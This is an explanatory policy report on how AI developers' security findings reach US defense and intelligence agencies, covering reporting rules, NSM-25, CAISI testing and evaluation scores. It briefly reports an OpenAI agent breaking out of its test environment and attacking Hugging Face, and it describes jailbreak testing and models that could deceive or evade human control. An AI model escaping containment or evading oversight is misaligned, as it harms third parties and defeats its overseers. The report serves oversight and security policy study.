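# How AI developers' knowledge of security threats reaches US defense and intelligence agencies, and what gets in the way

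## What AI developers know and who in government needs it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their models can find flaws in software, work through hard problems in biology and mathematics, and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. US defense and intelligence agencies have to guard against foreign states and criminals who use such models, and they increasingly use the models themselves. But the company that trained a model is the first to learn much of what matters about it, from test results, records of who uses it and for what, and logs of what went wrong.

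Vinh Nguyen, the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), described this dependence in a June 2026 assessment with Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. They wrote that the United States is a leading customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise but lack expertise in national security (CNAS 2025). A developer may therefore know what its model can do but have little idea whether that would interest a hostile government.

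### Five kinds of information

Some of the earliest warnings come from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, whether or not anyone has misused it. In spring 2026, Anthropic judged the hacking ability of its model Mythos too hazardous for a normal release. The evaluation was useful because it came before any attack. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recounts how the company set up Project Glasswing, a program that gave cyber defenders controlled access to the model.

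Developers also see evidence of hostile users. For example, a group of accounts, all active during office hours in one foreign capital, might ask a model to fix malware and draft emails that would trick defense contractors. The developer can see the requests and the payment details, but it may not know who is behind them. Information about hostile actors, their methods and their targets is called threat intelligence, and the government often has some to share in return. The official who ran the NSA's center for work with companies told The Washington Times (2024) that her team wanted to share what it knew about states misusing AI so that developers could disrupt them.

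There are two main ways to steal a model. A thief can copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it without the developer's safeguards. The other way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation doesn't require a break-in, because a rival could open thousands of accounts and collect the answers. To outsiders, this looks like ordinary customer use, so the developer's own traffic records are usually the best evidence. In June 2026, President Trump told the defense and intelligence agencies to help willing companies protect their models, including against distillation (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026).

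An incident report is a notice that a model or a developer's systems caused harm, escaped their limits, or suffered a breach or theft. In the summer of 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other firms then disclosed other breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

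Research discoveries are the newest kind of security knowledge that AI developers hold. On December 2, 2026, the NSA said that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). When an evaluation shows that a model is dangerous, the company can restrict access to it, but anyone who learns a mathematical method can use it, even without the model that found it.

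### The recipients

No single agency can use all of this knowledge. The table lists the main recipients. The NSA, CIA, FBI and Office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) belong to the intelligence community, the group of US intelligence agencies that the DNI coordinates. Some agencies in that group, including the NSA, are part of the Pentagon.

| Recipient | Main job | What it can do with a developer's report |
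|---|---|---|
| NSA | Collects signals intelligence, breaks codes, protects national security systems | Compare the report with foreign communications; test a model's hacking ability; warn operators of military and classified networks |
| Office of the DNI | Coordinates the intelligence community | Set other agencies looking for a threat; bring it to the President |
| CIA | Gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources | Find out whether a foreign government or group knows of a capability and wants it |
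| Pentagon (the Department of Defense, or Department of War in the Trump administration's usage) | Runs the armed forces and their networks and laboratories | Check a finding in its own laboratories; prepare forces and defenses |
| FBI | Investigates federal crimes and foreign spying inside the United States | Open a case, seek a warrant, notify victims |
| CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | Protects civilian federal networks and advises operators of critical infrastructure | Order civilian agencies to fix a flaw; alert banks, hospitals and utilities |
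| National Nuclear Security Administration, in the Energy Department | Maintains nuclear weapons and works against their spread | Judge, with secret weapons data, whether a model's answer would help a bomb-builder |
| CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the Commerce Department | Tests AI models and supports voluntary standards | Repeat a developer's test; bring in experts from other agencies |

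The NSA has been the most direct in asking for access to AI models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026, as quoted in Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Access could mean using a company's ordinary service, having a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. The June 2, 2026 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also made the NSA Director responsible for deciding which models count as covered frontier models, meaning those that pass a classified threshold of cyber capability.

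Companies usually reach the NSA through its AI Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center in September 2023 and said it would draw on foreign intelligence and help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, MeriTalk reported. The center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the part of the NSA that works with companies, and is meant to secure AI in national security systems and among military suppliers. By late 2026 it was called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which is also the title of its NSA web page.

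The NSA is likely to see both defensive and offensive uses for a new hacking capability that a developer tells it about. Defense One, drawing on reporting by The New York Times, described NSA experiments with Mythos that tested the defenses of US military networks and assessed the model's ability to find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. An intelligence agency may want to exploit a flaw that the developer hopes to see fixed.

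In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how companies can report and share details of security flaws in AI systems and of attacks in progress. Contributors included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats* (2025).

Since October 2026 the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, has also chaired the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's AI task force. One of its vice chairs, Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael, is responsible for building a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model past its safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On November 12 Michael told the task force about progress on the reporting standards, which were still unfinished.

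### Why a report to a civilian agency may go no further

For most developers, the official entry point is CAISI, a civilian office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the office's latest name, describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. CAISI is a research unit that reports to NIST's director, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, and it leads unclassified evaluations. It does not command troops, collect intelligence or conduct investigations.

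CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which lets experts from other agencies join in testing models for national security risks. Its founding members in November 2024 included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, CISA and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 participants came from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But a warning known to an NSA specialist who helps design a test has not necessarily reached the NSA Director. CAISI's published duties include coordinating evaluations with the Pentagon and the intelligence community, but not forwarding a company's warning to them, so somebody has to decide whether to pass it on and to whom. *After Mythos*, a May 2026 plan from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, would make the DNI's office a central hub for AI risk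 information, working with CAISI. The proposal suggests that reports do not yet travel reliably. Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies described a similar problem beyond AI at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on the 25 years since the attacks of September 11, 2001. "We are not sharing information," he said, in remarks that AFCEA reported.

Secrecy rules further separate AI developers from government agencies. The government classifies information if its release would harm national security, using three main levels: confidential, secret and top secret. People who handle classified information must keep it within approved systems and rooms, and leaking it can be a crime.

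A security clearance is a formal decision, made after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information up to a certain level. The holder must also need the information for their job, a requirement known as need to know. Most employees of AI companies have no clearance, so an official who hears their finding may be unable to tell them why it matters.

US intelligence agencies can't freely search AI developers' logs for threats. The NSA and the CIA are meant to gather intelligence on foreign powers, and the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and Executive Order 12333 restrict what they may collect about US citizens and companies. Some of these restrictions exist because investigations in the 1970s exposed spying on Americans. Developers' logs contain many Americans' conversations, so the agencies depend largely on what companies share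 or what investigators obtain through legal process.

### Six steps from a finding to a decision

For a finding to have any effect, someone at the company has to notice it, recognize that it matters for security, decide to disclose it, and find a lawful channel. The finding must then be clear enough for officials to understand, and it must reach someone who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, offers the closest published scheme. It divides the work among finders, a coordinator who sorts the reports, and defenders who respond.

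In a hypothetical case, a developer's test suggests a month before release that a new model gives people with some laboratory training help with a dangerous pathogen beyond what earlier models gave.

The developer will notice this only if it has run the right test. Some developers let outside specialists test their models for dangerous biological abilities, but access varies and companies often set the scope themselves, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*. The testing method also matters. In O'Brien and colleagues' scenario about a biological design tool, academic researchers bring out the dangerous capability by training the tool further and building software around it. A hurried team that only asks the model direct questions might miss such a capability.

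Recognizing the finding is harder, because a high test score is ambiguous. Hersman cites a 2025 study in which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but adds that the test measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. To judge whether a model offers meaningful new help, the developer would need to know where real weapons programs get stuck, and the government keeps much of that knowledge classified. An opinion article in TIME suggested that AI companies had retreated from some safety commitments partly because they lacked such data. The company's biologists might decide that the model is only repeating textbooks and record the finding only internally.

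If managers do take it seriously, they must decide whether to tell the government. O'Brien and colleagues found that companies feared leaks of trade secrets and damage to their reputations. Companies have had another reason to hesitate since June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and its safeguarded version, Fable, for more than two weeks over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. A manager with a release date four weeks away could reasonably ask for one more round of tests before telling the government.

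A developer that finds a biological risk may also lack a clear channel for reporting it. The June 2026 order does not help much because its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could greatly help someone make a pathogen and still not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI lists biosecurity among the risks it tests for and can make voluntary agreements with developers, so Hersman slightly overstates the problem when she writes that no ready-made mechanism exists for government and industry to share information on biological risks. But an agreement to test a model does not settle who else learns the result. The developer's lawyers may also worry about how staff confirmed the finding. O'Brien and colleagues point out that checking a dangerous capability can itself be illegal, for instance if it means making a controlled substance.

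If the developer reports to CAISI anyway, officials there have to understand the report, and a test designed for one company's model may not apply to another's. They may also misread its terms. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a "high" danger rating, which one reader might take to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand or more. The officials will want to know what the model told its testers and what the same people could have done with a search engine, but the developer may hesitate to put the most hazardous answers in writing.

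Last, the report must reach someone who can act. In the scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a coordinator passes the warning to a group led by the Pentagon and the Department of Health and Human Services. A Pentagon laboratory confirms the result, health officials work out which pathogens the tool could produce, and companies that make DNA to order improve their screening of customers' requests. CAISI's evaluators cannot order any of this. They might call a Pentagon colleague they know from the TRAINS Taskforce. That might be enough, but the colleague might be an expert in software testing with no authority over a biology laboratory. In the scenario, the defenders have a forecast six to twelve months before many others could build a similar tool, and any delay in passing on the report reduces that time.

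## Compulsory reports to the government, 2023 to January 2025

For most of 2023, AI developers in the United States had no general legal duty to tell the government what their models could do. In July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The commitments included testing models for security risks before release and sharing information about those risks with governments. But O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that anyone who wanted to report voluntarily had little guidance on how to start and no single office to contact.

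On October 30, 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first legal duty to report. Section 4.2(a) (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order applied this term to general-purpose AI models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples of such tasks included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating attacks on software, and evading human control through deception. A model qualified even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

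Companies had to report their current and planned training runs and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held the model weights, and what physical and digital security protected the weights. They had to provide the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out dangerous behavior, and describe what they had done to reduce the danger. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to disclose information.

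Until NIST issued guidance on testing, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report the results of any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, a model's ability to copy itself, and the use of software to influence real or virtual events. At least at first, it did not require them to run such tests, so a developer that had never looked for a biological risk had no result to report. The law firm Covington's summary, *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), described the order more broadly, as requiring red-teaming. NIST published a first draft on managing misuse risks in July 2024, according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

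The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry to support national defense. Section 705 allows the government to demand information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can meet defense needs. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), published in the Federal Register, explained how Commerce would use this power. Commerce argued that military suppliers would increasingly depend on advanced models, so the government had to know whether those models were reliable and hard to hack. It also argued that the government had to prepare for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons.

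The reports went to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also administers export controls. BIS sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline. Section 4.2 required Commerce to consult the Secretary of Defense and the DNI, among others, about which models the reporting duty should cover, but it did not require Commerce to pass the reports on to them. Section 705 also bars the government from disclosing what it collects unless the President finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Little public information exists about which companies answered the survey or whether anyone at the NSA saw the answers.

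### What a computing threshold catches and misses

A model can't be tested before it exists, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for its ability. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

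A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. The 6 is made up of two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) when the model processes a token, and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. A model with 500 billion parameters and 34 trillion training tokens would need

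6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.4 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26 operations

which is just over the threshold. With 33 trillion tokens the total would be 9.9 × 10^25, and the developer would not have to report the model. The method of counting matters too. Commerce later proposed that a multiplication combined with an addition should count as two operations. A company that counted the pair as one would arrive at 5.1 × 10^25 for the larger run and conclude that it owed no report.

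A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use when it plans the run, so the government could learn of a powerful model months before anyone could test it. The rule for computing clusters also helped give early notice, because any cluster it covered could plausibly produce a model that passed the threshold. It covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which at full speed would perform 10^26 operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs are slower.

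In 2024 the threshold covered few models, if any. Commerce wrote that "all or virtually all models in use" fell below it, and estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This was partly intentional. O'Brien and colleagues described such thresholds as a first screen that mostly separated future models from existing ones.

They also warned that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Users can improve a finished model with further training or added software. Distillation may give a rival some of a stronger model's abilities using far less computation than the threshold.

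Section 4.2(a) also did not expressly require even the largest developers to report hostile users or break-ins. The duty to report who possessed a model's weights might have covered a stolen copy, but a company's lawyers could have argued that it did not.

### The proposed rule for quarterly reports

On September 11, 2024, BIS published its proposal for regular reports and invited comments until October 11. On the 15th of January, April, July and October, companies would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. A company that stopped such work would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Failure to comply could bring civil and criminal penalties,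 according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

The proposal went further than the order by having BIS ask for other information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", in addition to training, weights and red-team results. That wording was broad enough to cover hostile users and security breaches, if BIS chose to ask about them. The proposal also moved biological models to a separate survey. It dropped the requirement that the machines in a reportable cluster be in a single data center, but raised the minimum speed of the network connecting them from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

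This timetable suited planning better than warning. If a company answered BIS's questions in mid-May and discovered a week later that its model could break into power plants' control systems, its next notice would not be due until July 15. It would then have 30 days to answer the questions that followed, so BIS might not learn of the discovery until mid-August. The proposal had no faster procedure for urgent findings. A 2022 law that O'Brien and colleagues cite as a precedent sets a 72-hour limit for critical infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to CISA.

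Hinckley Allen expected a final rule within months, but Commerce had not issued one when the administration changed in January 2025. Commerce also appears to have given no public notice of formally withdrawing the proposed rule.

### Four gaps and a proposed process

O'Brien and colleagues had already examined the weaknesses of this system in June 2024. They grouped the problems into four gaps:

- **Evaluation gap.** Experts doubted that existing tests would catch the most serious dangers, and there was no public standard for which tests to run. Many interviewees independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead nervous companies to flood officials with reports, or to hold reports back for fear that legal protections would not cover them.
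- **Reporting gap.** Besides the commercial fears that companies had about reporting, testers faced legal risks. If a model worked out classified nuclear information, the person who prompted it might face prosecution under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act. Employees and outside testers had no whistleblower protection, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.
- **Coordination gap.** No office had the job and resources to collect reports and send them to whoever could act. BIS received the compulsory reports, but it was not in a position to share information gathered under section 705 among agencies on the scale needed.
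- **Defense gap.** Some dangers had no clear owner. Health agencies could take on biological risks and CISA could take on cyber risks, but no agency was obviously responsible for a model that deceived its operators or acted on its own.

The coordination gap matters most for the defense and intelligence agencies, because a company could obey the order in full and BIS might still not pass its warning on to them.

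The proposed remedy borrows from the way security researchers handle flaws in software. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and delays publication while the maker prepares a fix. A coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, may help the two sides and warn others who are at risk. This practice, known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure, gives defenders a head start on attackers. O'Brien and colleagues adapted it to AI as follows:

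1. A finder, such as a developer's own staff, an outside tester or an independent researcher, discovers a dangerous capability and reports it to the developer and a government coordinator. The report gives the test results, the safeguards and the computing power used. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a competitor or a spy might want.
2. The coordinator checks what kind of danger the report describes and how urgent it is, using a shared set of priority levels similar to the one CISA uses for software flaws.
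3. The coordinator sends the report to a standing working group for that kind of danger, with one agency in the lead.
4. The group verifies the finding and organizes a response, while the developer tightens security or restricts access to the model. A threat that could kill hundreds of people or more goes to the President and the National Security Council.
5. Agencies and companies build defenses before the capability becomes widely known or available.

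In the paper's cyber scenario, a developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure without human help. The coordinator alerts CISA, which confirms the result and informs the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find weaknesses in infrastructure, and the operators repair them. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect.

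AI capabilities differ from software flaws, which the software maker can often remove with an update. An AI developer can restrict its own model, but it cannot stop a competitor from building another with the same capability, or recall weights it has already published. O'Brien and colleagues accept that defenders gain time only if hostile actors do not know about a capability or cannot obtain a model that has it.

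They estimated that the coordinating office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. They suggested placing it in BIS, the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI in 2025), CISA or an Energy Department office, and wanted Congress to give the system its own legal basis.

The paper's provisional list of working groups does not include the NSA, even in the group for cyberattacks, which CISA would lead. The Pentagon would join the chemical and biological groups through its Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The paper mentions that the government could use the intelligence community to track foreign interest in a capability, but it gives intelligence agencies no regular place in the process. This is a weakness because the response to a new hacking capability depends partly on whether a foreign government already has it.

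### How NSM-25 divided the testing

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden issued on October 24, 2024, gave the national security agencies a clearer role. It divided responsibility for testing AI models by subject and by whether the work was classified (White House, 2024). The deadlines below are calculated from the number of days the memorandum allowed.

| Agency | Main task | Deadline |
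|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | Lead voluntary, unclassified tests before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for dangerous autonomous behavior | Test at least two frontier models by April 22, 2025, if companies cooperated |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Build the capacity for rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations | February 21, 2025 |
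| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Test for nuclear and radiological risks, using secret weapons data where necessary | Seek to build the capacity by February 21, 2025; complete first evaluations by April 22, 2025 |
| Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute, in consultation with the Pentagon | Plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks | May 22, 2025 |

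NSM-25 also required any agency that tested a model to share the results with the Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The Institute would report the risks it found in its own early tests to the President's national security adviser, the developer and other agencies "as appropriate". The Institute and the Energy Department would each send the President a report at least once a year. If the NSA found that a model could seriously endanger the public, the Institute would normally be the one to tell the developer.

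This created a route for sharing test results between civilian and intelligence agencies, which the BIS reports lacked. But the testing was voluntary. MeriTalk's *White House Unveils AI Guidance for National Security, Bolstering AISI* noted that the Institute had already signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. It could not compel other developers to sign. The memorandum's section on testing also did not direct anyone to give the NSA or the Energy Department the compulsory reports that BIS held. From those reports, they could have learned which models were coming and what the developers had already found.

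### The revocation

All the deadlines in the table fell after Biden left office. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That document revokes dozens of orders and gives no specific reason for ending the AI reports. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) credited free markets and entrepreneurs with the country's lead in AI and called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, saying it hindered innovation.

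The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, also objected on legal grounds to using a Cold War defense law to impose testing and reporting requirements on AI. Even O'Brien and colleagues, who wanted stronger compulsory reporting, warned that the government had historically used section 705 only for limited surveys of the defense industry, so a complex set of reports with no end date might not survive a court challenge. This objection is stronger against the proposed quarterly reporting rule than against the January 2024 survey, since section 705 expressly allows the government to gather information for industry studies.

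The claim that the reports held back innovation is weaker. Companies did not need the government's approval to train or release a model. Commerce estimated that its rule would take all the newly affected companies combined 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. A leak of trade secrets could have harmed them far more than the paperwork, and BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

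The main argument for keeping the duty was that without it, the government would learn only what companies chose to disclose. Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data* quotes an official statement that the rule would help the government "keep pace with new developments in AI technology". But supporters had no public example of a danger the reports had revealed. The answers were confidential, and hardly any model had yet crossed the threshold.

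The revocation of Biden's order ended Commerce's mandate to require reports on training plans, model security, red-team results and large computing clusters. The order's instructions to NIST and the Energy Department to develop testing guidance and tools also lapsed, although NSM-25 repeated some of them. The Defense Production Act did not change. Trump also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

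Trump did not revoke NSM-25 that day. He gave his national security adviser 45 days to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind, but did not replace NSM-25 until June 2026. For almost a year and a half, therefore, the NSA and the Energy Department still had formal instructions to test advanced models, even though developers no longer had a general federal duty to report training one.

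## Voluntary model testing through the Commerce Department, 2024 to May 2026

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a voluntary memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, setting out how the Institute would get access to their major new models before and after release. Both agreements remained in effect after the duty to report ended. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the Institute also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. These agreements and later ones became the government's main standing channel for learning what unreleased models could do.

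### From safety institute to standards center

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the Institute into CAISI, complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Despite this criticism, CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of dangerous capabilities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It would also assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contained hidden backdoors. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement did not mention models that act dangerously on their own, which the Institute was supposed to test for under NSM-25, but its wording did not rule them out.

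The following month, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 policies. The plan called for CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the national security risks of frontier models, and for NIST and other agencies to prioritize recruitment, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. CAISI was to lead the evaluations in coordination with agencies that specialize in cyber, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, according to a summary by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The plan also recommended that CAISI work with the intelligence community, the Energy Department and the White House to collect and distribute intelligence about foreign frontier AI projects, according to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). These were all recommendations to government agencies, and none required developers to submit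 models.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's priorities. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments, which the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. NIST did not publish their text with the announcement, so it is hard to tell what else changed.

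The Commerce Department removed its announcement within a week without explanation, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, later reported that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI. The testing continued after the removal.

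### How an evaluation works

An evaluation starts when a developer agrees to provide a model. NIST (2026) listed the usual terms in March slides for its advisory committee. CAISI gets privileged access before and after release, and the company waives its terms of service so that testers can jailbreak the model and probe it for security flaws. Without the waiver, trying to get a nerve agent recipe out of the model would break the company's rules.

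Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers can use these versions to measure abilities that the safeguards might hide. For example, the version sold to customers might refuse to explain how to attack a power grid even if the model is capable of explaining it. Intelligence agencies need to know about such abilities because a thief who copied the model's weights could remove the safeguards too. Testers can also try the customer version to see how hard its safeguards are to defeat.

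CAISI leads the testing, sometimes with its British counterpart. In late 2024, the two institutes had a limited period to test OpenAI's o1 model before its release. They ran separate but complementary tests of its abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development, according to NIST. Their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes the model tested as "a version of" o1. Developers often keep adjusting a model until its release, so early results may not exactly match the released version.

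Experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI chairs. The Pentagon's founding representatives included its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA. According to NIST, the taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Its members agreed to develop new tests and run joint red-team exercises. By May 2026, evaluators from across the government could join CAISI's tests and regularly gave feedback through the taskforce. An NSA specialist might therefore help choose the hacking tasks for a new model and see firsthand how it performed.

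NIST has not explained when testing moves to a classified setting. The most likely cases are tests that are themselves secret, such as asking a model to break into a copy of a military network or comparing its answers with real weapons designs. The model would then have to run on approved computers, and company employees without clearances could not see the questions or answers. Under the June 2026 orders, the NSA also took on its own classified benchmarking.

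The developer gets the results in confidence. OpenAI, for example, received the o1 findings before it released the model. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) announced that both companies had improved their security because of CAISI's research and tests. OpenAI wrote at the time that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a web browser and other tools on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws could have taken control of the customer's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

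### The last step to the Pentagon and the NSA

Much less is public about how results get from CAISI to the agencies that might act on them. In slides from March 2026, NIST gave three goals for the TRAINS Taskforce, one of which was to distribute findings to national security agencies "for use in their mission space". The slides do not give a procedure for this. Neither they nor the announcements of the agreements specify who chooses the recipients, how quickly CAISI must pass on a serious finding, or whether the Pentagon receives full results or a summary.

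According to the slides, developers and CAISI share evaluation results confidentially to improve safeguards and testing methods. It isn't clear whether CAISI needs a developer's consent to give those results to the NSA. Companies presumably know that other agencies see some of them, since the taskforce's membership is public. But a company that shares a model so that CAISI can help secure it may not expect the NSA, which also breaks into foreign networks, to use the findings.

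An agency probably learns of a result fastest when one of its own staff helped run the test. If an NSA expert saw a model find unknown flaws in the routers that military bases use, the agency could know the same day.

Technical findings can also reach senior officials without having much influence. By the time the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos and Fable in June 2026, CAISI's director had reportedly been briefed on the models' technical capabilities, and his staff appeared to have run tests days earlier. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among White House advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

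### What CAISI has published

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not give a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many concerned hacking or weapons, or how often a result changed a company's plans. NIST published only some of the reports.

One of the most detailed evaluations is NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). CAISI did not need an agreement to test this Chinese model, because its developer, DeepSeek, had published the weights. In April 2026, CAISI ran the model on cloud computers and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the setup worked. It then gave the model nine sets of tasks covering five subjects. CAISI had committed to these tests in advance, so it could not pick tasks on which the model did badly. Two of the sets were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained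 on them.

The hacking tasks came from 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. PortBench, which CAISI built itself, asks a model to rewrite a software tool in another programming language. These are some of the results:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
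| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting software (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Expert science questions (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is

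p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. Solving a hard task therefore raises a model's estimated ability more than solving an easy one would suggest from the percentage alone, and CAISI can compare models across tests of different difficulty.

CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would have odds of about 3 to 1 (75%) and GPT-5.5 would have odds of about 12.5 to 1 (93%).

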